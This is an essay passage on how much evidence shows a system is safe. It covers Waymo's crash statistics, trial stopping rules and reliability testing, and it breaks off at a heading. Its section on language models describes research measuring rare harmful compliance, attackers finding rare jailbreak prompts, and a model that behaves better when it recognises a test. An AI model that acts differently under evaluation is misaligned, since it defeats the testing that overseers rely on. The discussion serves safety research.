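| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers, a reduction of 94.82 per cent. That means human drivers would have been expected to have about 58 such crashes, while Waymo's cars had 3.

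Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the counties where its taxis operate and estimates of how far people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods, so they weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. They include crashes regardless of who caused them, and count anyone hurt, whether inside the Waymo or not.

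Some of the choices Waymo's researchers made favour the company. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so the researchers raise the human benchmark for injury crashes to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They make no such correction for serious injuries, but they may undercount Waymo's serious crashes. They ask for a police report only if somebody alleged a serious injury or a death when Waymo first reported the crash, so they could miss an injury that seemed moderate at first and that the police later recorded as serious. But even if the true number of serious crashes were 20 instead of 3, it would still be only about a third of the number expected from human drivers.

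### Would these numbers have stopped a trial?

If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark, the probability of 3 or fewer serious crashes when 58 were expected would be about 2 in a billion trillion. The strictest threshold in the earlier examples of stopping boundaries was 0.000005, for O'Brien and Fleming's first look. The number of times people have looked at the data usually matters, but it hardly matters here, because someone could have checked 10,000 times, required a p-value below 0.000005 each time, and still have stopped.

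A small p-value only rules out luck, and the more serious worry is that the benchmark is wrong. Suppose it overstates the danger of human drivers by a factor of four, and the right number to expect was 14.5. The chance of seeing 3 or fewer would then be about 1 in 3,000, which still passes the Haybittle-Peto boundary of 0.001. The benchmark would have to be off by more than a factor of four for the result to miss that boundary.

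The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. With only 3 serious crashes, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits, especially when they have recorded few events. People don't seem to have made a similar mistake by citing Waymo's record during a lucky run, because the reduction has stayed above 90 per cent since September 2025, which was before Slotkin's first article, and the cars have driven more than half of their miles since then.

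Waymo's cars have been in at least three more serious crashes since June. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes one in Los Angeles in July, in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian and then crossed the road into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes another there in September, in which a speeding SUV crossed three lanes of traffic and hit a Waymo. The Machine Record also describes an October crash in Atlanta, in which a speeding car struck an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. If the police record all three as serious, Waymo's total will double to at least 6. But the cars have recently been driving about 16 million miles a month, so by the end of October the number expected from human drivers over the same distance would have risen to about 72.

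Schneier contrasts Slotkin's argument with the opposite one, from the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of its two writers finds it odd that companies still test self-driving cars after so many deaths, when regulators would surely have halted a drug trial. Schneier calls both arguments compelling, but the book's argument is much weaker by the standards of medical trials, because a data monitoring board compares deaths between groups. In CAST, patients on the placebo died too, and the board acted only because many more had died on the drugs.

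### Deaths are too rare to judge

Slotkin told NPR that self-driving cars might eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death (NHPR, *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*). Waymo's record can't yet support a claim about deaths. At the US average of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 3.4 deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average car, they would still have about a 3 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. Even a record of zero deaths would not reach any of the three stopping boundaries at an early look.

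The record isn't perfect. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist.

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by September 2025, when they had driven 127 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, but the 3 crashes in its most serious category include any fatal ones. In December 2025 Slotkin already knew of three serious crashes, two fatal and one with a serious injury, and blamed the Waymo for none of them. The number of fatal crashes was therefore probably still two at the end of June 2026, though it could be higher if Waymo was still waiting for a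 police report.

Two people can look at these crashes and reach opposite conclusions. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who divided 127 million miles by two fatal crashes. This gives one for every 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death for every 80 million. (Zipper, who writes about transport, first gave the American figure as 123 million and later corrected it.)

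The Argument replies that this compares two different things. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. Together they have driven 200,000 miles for one death, but each car has driven only 100,000 miles for each fatal crash it was in. Raifman's figure for Waymo is of the second kind and the national average is of the first. The Argument estimates that human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so Waymo looked slightly better than average. On the same basis we would expect about 5 fatal crashes by June 2026. If Waymo's cars were no better than average, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of 2 or fewer. The Argument's correction is right, but neither calculation shows much. (The article discloses that its writer's wife works at Google.)

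Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has studied self-driving car safety for many years. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he says that Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Zipper reports a higher estimate from Koopman, of around two billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the company can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

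When deaths are too rare to measure reliably, The Argument proposes counting serious injuries instead, which in medical terms makes them a surrogate endpoint for deaths. Serious injuries are much closer to the outcome people care about than the extra heartbeats that proved so misleading as a surrogate in CAST. An extra heartbeat is a different kind of event from a death, but the same crash may kill one person and only injure another. It would therefore be surprising if a car that had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers killed as many people as they do.

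Waymo's cars could still crash less often than human drivers without killing fewer people. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that passengers in robotaxis may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make each crash deadlier. Waymo requires passengers to wear them, but not everyone complies. A car could also avoid thousands of ordinary crashes and then make one terrible mistake that no human driver would make. Experts can reasonably expect Waymo's cars to kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the safety record hasn't yet shown this.

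### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo chooses where its cars go, and it has mostly chosen places without much snow. Nobody randomly assigned passengers, streets or journeys to it. Its cars are also newer than most, while the benchmark includes people driving old cars, or driving drunk or tired. Some of the difference in safety may come from these things rather than from the quality of the driving.

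The right comparison depends on whose risk is being judged. A pedestrian wants to know whether replacing the usual car with a Waymo makes the road more dangerous, so the right comparison is with the average driver, including drunk drivers. A passenger who would otherwise take an ordinary taxi wants a comparison with sober professional drivers, but Waymo says that nobody publishes the data for one. The insurer Swiss Re came closer in a study with Waymo that compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer cars explain only a little of the gap.

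Koopman also objects that many of Waymo's cars are empty. According to the California State Assembly, they drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, but carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so Koopman would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if they crashed just as often. But airbags go off in a bad crash whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. An empty car can also hit a pedestrian, and pedestrian injuries fell by even more.

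Remote staff can also give a Waymo information when its software is uncertain what to do, and outsiders don't know how often this happens. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its car safe without describing this "human babysitting". The help makes little difference to the comparison with human drivers, because passengers get the car and the remote staff together. It would matter more if Waymo expanded faster than it could hire staff, or if thousands of cars sent requests at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

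Liu mainly complains that nobody has published an unbiased analysis, because Waymo decides what to release. The Argument points out that anyone can download the crash reports and mileage figures. It asked Timothy Lee, whose publication Understanding AI regularly checks the reports, whether Waymo was withholding anything important. Lee could think of nothing obvious, but said the analysis would be more credible if somebody else did it and that "no one else has picked up the baton". Researchers who doubt Waymo's benchmark could build their own.

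Even a much safer car could lead to more crashes if it made people travel more. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20 per cent safer but increase total driving by 30 per cent. Crashes would then rise by 4 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo's advantage is much larger than 20 per cent. To cause more injury crashes than it prevents, it would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it replaced. But Waymo's advantage reduces crashes only if its trips replace human driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home adds a small crash risk without taking any human driving off the road. We can't learn how many passengers are like that by comparing crashes per mile.

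Liu would also like to see designed experiments, and a randomised one would be quite easy. A taxi app could randomly assign each willing passenger to a Waymo or a human driver, much as a computer assigned the Swedish mammograms. At the injury rates in Waymo's comparison, five million miles in each group would produce about 3 injury crashes with Waymo and 19 with human drivers. That difference would be convincing, and Waymo's cars now drive that far in less than two weeks. The best time to run this trial was before the record became so one-sided. It is harder to justify now because many experts would think that half the passengers were getting the worse option.

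Slotkin's comparison seems right for injuries on city streets in the kinds of places where Waymo already operates. As with rabies vaccination, the effect is large enough to settle the question without a randomised trial. Each objection could shrink Waymo's advantage somewhat, but all of them together seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1,024 injury crashes and 183.

### Starting the count again after an update

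Waymo's mileage total combines miles driven with many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says it is difficult to draw firm conclusions about a technology that keeps changing (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Koopman told Zipper that a bad update could turn the car into "a death machine" next Tuesday, and wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update and begin counting again.

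Waymo answers that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison. It also says it tests every new version before release and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is common in this field. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine data on cars from several manufacturers to see whether the technology helps.

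The first part of this answer was more convincing when the fleet was small. Waymo's cars now drive 16 million miles a month, or about 3.7 million a week. Human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes over that weekly distance, and Waymo's cars have been having two or three. If the whole fleet switched to a new version on Monday, a week would probably be enough to show whether it still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The same comparison would take a couple of months for serious injuries and years for deaths.

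So Waymo could start a new count of miles and common injuries with each major software version without losing much information, and publish those results beside the total. This would catch an update that made the cars worse at ordinary driving, but would probably miss one that made them dangerous only in rare situations.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into stretches of freeway closed for construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" as the car went through traffic cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

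California restricted the service, and Waymo paused freeway trips across the country and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to update their software. According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the update improved how the cars recognise construction zones and plan routes around them. From late July the company gradually returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

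On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another appeared to try to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

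The order applied only to California, but Waymo again paused freeway trips everywhere. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was still in force on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. Waymo told Sataua that the November incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

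Waymo reported 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and was called a hazard a few weeks later, but the two claims concern different roads. Its benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to make a comparison. So the published record doesn't show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers on freeways.

California acted before anyone was hurt, and a strict statistician might object that there was no evidence of harm. Human drivers also enter construction zones, sometimes with terrible results, and the department hasn't published a comparison with Waymo's cars. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway, the ban could cause some injuries, because passengers will make those trips with human drivers instead.

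The department still had good reasons for its decision. It knew what the fault was and had seen the company's first attempt to fix it fail. The people most at risk were construction workers on foot beside fast traffic, who had not agreed to take part. Researchers accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. There was also an alternative, as there is to a treatment in a trial, because Waymo could still drive passengers through the city, though more slowly.

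The episode also weakens one of Slotkin's arguments. When NPR's interviewer mentioned that Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses, Slotkin replied that human drivers do this hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that a software update can quickly correct a robot's mistake. An update does reach every car at once, but in this case the company recalled the fleet, updated it and returned it to service, and within about three months cars were entering construction zones again.

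### Does evidence for one use carry over to another?

Waymo's crash rate is fairly consistent across cities. Its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mainly because human driving is much more dangerous in San Francisco. If Waymo opened in another warm American city, it would be reasonable to expect a similar crash rate from its cars, but the safety gain would depend largely on how dangerous the city's streets already were.

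The evidence is much weaker for places where driving conditions differ from those in Waymo's record. According to The New Republic, New York City's mayor recently let Waymo's permit to test there expire. New York gets snow, and Waymo's record includes little driving in snow, so the city could reasonably refuse a general release. Refusing tests is harder to justify, because without them nobody will find out how well the cars drive there.

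The question is even less settled for other companies' cars. A spokesperson for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Zipper that there isn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. According to The Argument, critics make a similar mistake in reverse when they blame Waymo for the failures of "robotaxis" in general. It compares this to judging passenger jets by the crashes of small private planes.

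A safety record in one setting may not hold in another, and medicine has the same problem whenever doctors use a drug for something new. Doctors first extended the drugs in CAST to people with mild arrhythmias, and later avoided one of them, flecainide, even in patients the trial had never studied. The equivalent mistakes with Waymo would be to treat its record on city streets as proof that it is ready for freeways, or to ban it from city streets because of what happened on freeways. California avoided the second mistake by letting the city service continue.

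Some of what makes Waymo safer in cities should also help on freeways, since its cars don't get drunk or look at their phones. It is plausible that they will eventually do better than human drivers there, which is a reason to keep testing. Waymo is testing outside California with specialists behind the wheel who can take over if a car heads for the cones. These tests could produce useful evidence quite soon, because researchers don't have to wait for a crash and can count how often a car tries to enter a closed lane. California has told Waymo to show that its cars can detect construction zones and respond to them safely. It would help both sides if the state also said how many construction zones the cars must pass and how many mistakes it would accept.

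## How much testing does it take to rule out a rare disaster?

California noticed the fault in Waymo's cars because it happened several times in a few months. Other faults are so rare that a system can pass a very long test without showing them. So testers who have seen no failures still need to know how often the system might fail.

Suppose each test has the same chance *p* of ending in failure, and no test affects the next. The chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

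(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. An AI system that has read 3,000 X-rays without a dangerous mistake might still make one in every 1,000 X-rays.

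| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Time for the clean run at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

Good systems often fail such a test too. A system that fails at half the rate the testers want to rule out has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of that rate has a 74 per cent chance. Drug trials have the same limits, which is why nobody confirmed a rare bowel complication of the RotaShield vaccine until after its release.

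In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. (Waymo's taxis have now covered almost that distance, but not without fatal crashes.)

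Showing an improvement takes much longer. Over 275 million miles, we would expect about 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with a car that is 20 per cent safer, a difference too small to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion.

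According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), these larger figures rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That hardly matters for the 5 billion miles, which would involve about 43 deaths. But for a car with 90 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, the same formula gives only 31 million miles. Human drivers would average a third of a death over that distance, so completing it without a death would be almost no evidence that the car is safer.

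### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades earlier. Regulators often want a critical aircraft system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

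Fixing bugs doesn't remove the need for long testing. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so each later bug takes longer to appear and fixing it improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

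Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a failure-free test. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). So software that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, but about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. In one of their examples, a person believes after a 1,000-hour test that the software has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another million hours. That person must have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test.

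Freedman's second condition requires that a trial be able to settle the disagreement among experts. If they disagree about whether a system would cause a disaster once in a billion uses, no trial of a practical size will settle the question, even if it proves that the system is better on average.

Some readers took the 1993 article to mean that testers can never show a failure rate below some fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more use, but the result then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs makes mistakes.

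### How much testing can prior evidence save?

Testers usually know how engineers designed the system and what earlier checks found, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine that knowledge with the test results. But the answer can depend heavily on beliefs that nobody can justify in detail.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only one or two beliefs, then assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst assumption about the remaining 10 per cent of probability is that the car is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect.

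The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and the assessor wants 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence. A car 100 times safer than human drivers has a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 47 per cent for the slightly dangerous car. A deathless record over that distance is about 2.1 times as likely with the safe car, so it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs only 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

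With only 10 per cent confidence at the start, the assessor needs 476 million miles. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

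An assessor who is initially 50 per cent confident that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles of driving without a death to become 95 per cent confident. Someone who starts at 95 per cent needs no road testing, because they have already assumed what the testing is meant to show.

The saving in test miles also disappears if people die. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues would want 79 billion miles before accepting that a car was 20 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with RAND's 5 billion. Their assessor was 90 per cent confident at the start, but only that the car was 100 times safer, and 43 deaths in 5 billion miles would make that very hard to believe.

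So a great deal depends on the evidence for the 90 per cent, and a company's past success is unlikely to provide it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should give the next attempt an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. No company has built eight self-driving systems that it knows to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and proving this for one system would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

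The confidence has to come from the design instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety system that engineers can check by conventional methods and that does something simple, such as stopping the car. Engineers can sometimes argue that very simple software has no faults left. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving software as a whole, because that software relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated task.

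### Estimating rare failures in language models

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. Researchers can learn more than that from testing a language model, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times and calculate how likely it was to give each answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. When the researchers took only the answer that its own probabilities favoured, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent. For the model that did best, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These models are well behind today's best, but the experiment shows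 that testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computing, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gave harmful answers much more often. They then sampled from the unsafe version and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 samples without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that.

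In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and draw more of their samples from the ones that seem most likely to end badly. They don't use an unsafe version of the model.

Researchers can also forecast failures on questions nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a set of questions was to produce a bad answer. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest to estimate how much riskier the worst question in a larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to show that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

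These methods can greatly reduce the testing needed for a known kind of failure. They help less with a failure nobody has thought of, because researchers must be able to recognise a bad answer before they can estimate how often one occurs.

Small failure rates matter because companies' models answer billions of queries a day. A failure that happens once in a billion queries could happen every day. That much use would also provide the 3 billion trials in the table within days, if somebody noticed the failures.

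### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble real use. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore test one set of phrasings thoroughly and learn little about the ones users choose.

OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues replay people's conversations with earlier models, let the new model respond, and count how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, 92 per cent of the time, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common. Public collections of conversations also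 gave useful predictions, so researchers outside OpenAI could do something similar.

A language model may recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual, a problem that drug trials don't have. If it does, a million clean tests show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. Using real conversations also helps with this by removing most of the clues, though perhaps not all of them. But the method can't detect very rare failures, because there are only so many conversations to replay.

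Random testing is also a poor measure of the risk from people who are trying to make a system fail. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion. Testers who choose prompts at random will probably never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and post it online. The risk then depends on how long a determined person would need to find the prompt. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to what works, so the forecasts could be far too low for attackers who do.

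Updates are a further problem. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version needs when the old one has a good record. Suppose version A of a self-driving car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no more dangerous, B needs no road testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B needs 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, more than twice A's total.

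This is odd, because A's good record shouldn't count against B. It happens because the assessor began with strong evidence about A's design but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. If the developer can supply equally strong evidence about B's design, the assessor can start again and ask for 69 million miles. So a developer that updates its system often would benefit from repeating the design checks each time, as well as the road tests.

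### One fault in a thousand copies

Copies of the same software can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of one X-ray system. The copies might fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous error on any given day. Or they might fail only together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that a shared fault causes a dangerous error at every hospital. In both cases we would expect 1,000 errors over 1,000 days.

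| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Likely number on the worst of 1,000 days | 5 or 6 | 1,000 |
| Chance of passing a three-day test of all the copies | 5% | 99.7% |

Hospitals could probably cope with one error a day nationwide, but a thousand on the same morning might be more than the available specialists could correct, especially if they had other patients to treat.

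The shared fault is also much harder to find. Running all 1,000 copies for three days without an error gives testers 3,000 clean results, which would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if the copies failed independently. But if the copies can only fail together, each day counts as one test, so the testers would need about 3,000 days, or eight years.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A fault in software that the switches shared caused the outage.

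Programs written by separate teams don't fail independently, which limits how much safety engineers gain by having one system check another. Suppose they run three programs and accept whatever answer at least two of them give. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

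Testing may not reveal the problem either. If two programs fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. A developer that uses one language model to check another should therefore be careful about multiplying their failure rates, particularly if both learned from similar data.

### Near misses, stress tests and safety arguments

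Near misses and minor accidents are much more common than disasters, so testers can learn from them sooner. Kalra and Paddock found that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its self-driving cars match human drivers on deaths, but only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match on injuries.

However, these events are surrogate endpoints, and some are poor ones. Companies that test self-driving cars count how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trend in takeovers helps a company plan its testing but can't by itself support a claim about safety. Takeovers may become rarer because engineers have fixed many common, fairly harmless problems, while a rare, deadly one remains.

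Records of near misses also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a monitor that decides whether to override a car's plan. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice when it shouldn't and misses two real dangers. If the company had recorded only "four failures", nobody could tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to make cautious allowances for the missing detail.

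A stress test puts a system under worse conditions than it should ever meet. This works well for a bridge, because a bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of an unlucky combination of events, so it can survive a hard test and then fail on an easy case. They see stress tests of software mainly as a way to find bugs.

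The same is true when testers deliberately search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Finding one shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, and if they find none, they may have searched in the wrong places. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that got language models to use extreme amounts of computing power and estimated how often this would happen in ordinary use. The estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts that the researchers treated as ordinary.

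A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so critics can find the weak steps more easily. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the Bayesian method as one way to support a claim about a car's failure rate, but still calls for some road testing of every software version.

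The argument that a system is safe may itself be wrong. In his talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini said that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often mistaken, and not because of dishonesty. Even a small chance of a mistake can account for most of the risk. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system will fail once in a billion uses, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning is flawed and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of failure per use is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, a thousand times the rate in the safety case.

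Engineers can also design a system so that its safety depends less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers must never assume that safety-critical software will fail less than once in 10,000 times it has to act. If the station needs to be safer than that, they have to add separate safety mechanisms. Testers can check a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 failure-free trials, which is often practical. An AI developer could do the same by adding a simple device that shuts the system down when something goes wrong, as long as the device doesn't fail in the same situations as the AI.

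## When does the cost of waiting outweigh what more testing would teach?

Testing can seldom rule out a rare disaster, so at some point somebody has to decide whether another year of testing is worthwhile. Equipoise helps little with this decision because it depends on whether experts disagree, not on how much harm a mistake would do or how many people would die during the wait. Experts could disagree about a one-in-a-billion fault for decades, and keeping the system in trials all that time might lead to more deaths than the fault would.

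### Release on balance, or hold back until proven safe

One alternative to equipoise is to release a system as soon as its expected benefit is positive. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an X-ray system would save ten more lives a year than the doctors it replaces, and a 40 per cent chance that it would save five fewer. Its expected benefit is four lives a year (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). A hospital that waits for a statistically significant result gives up an expected four lives a year to satisfy a convention. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, defend this approach, arguing that the choice of treatment should depend on expected benefit alone and that whether to gather more evidence for later decisions is a separate question.

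The opposite rule is to hold a system back until its developer has shown that it is safe. This strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the risk. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a milder form, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible environmental damage.

There is a good case for caution. An expected benefit is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and the probability of a hidden flaw is usually a guess, often made by a company that profits from guessing low. The harm from releasing a dangerous system may also be irreversible, whereas a society that has waited too long can still release the system next year. And the people at risk often never agreed to bear that risk.

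But waiting isn't safe either. People can die while a useful system sits unused, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a faulty one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. The expected-benefit rule has a different weakness. If the hospital applies it without considering further evidence, it would switch the system on today even if a cheap test next month could reveal a fatal flaw.

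### What more evidence is worth

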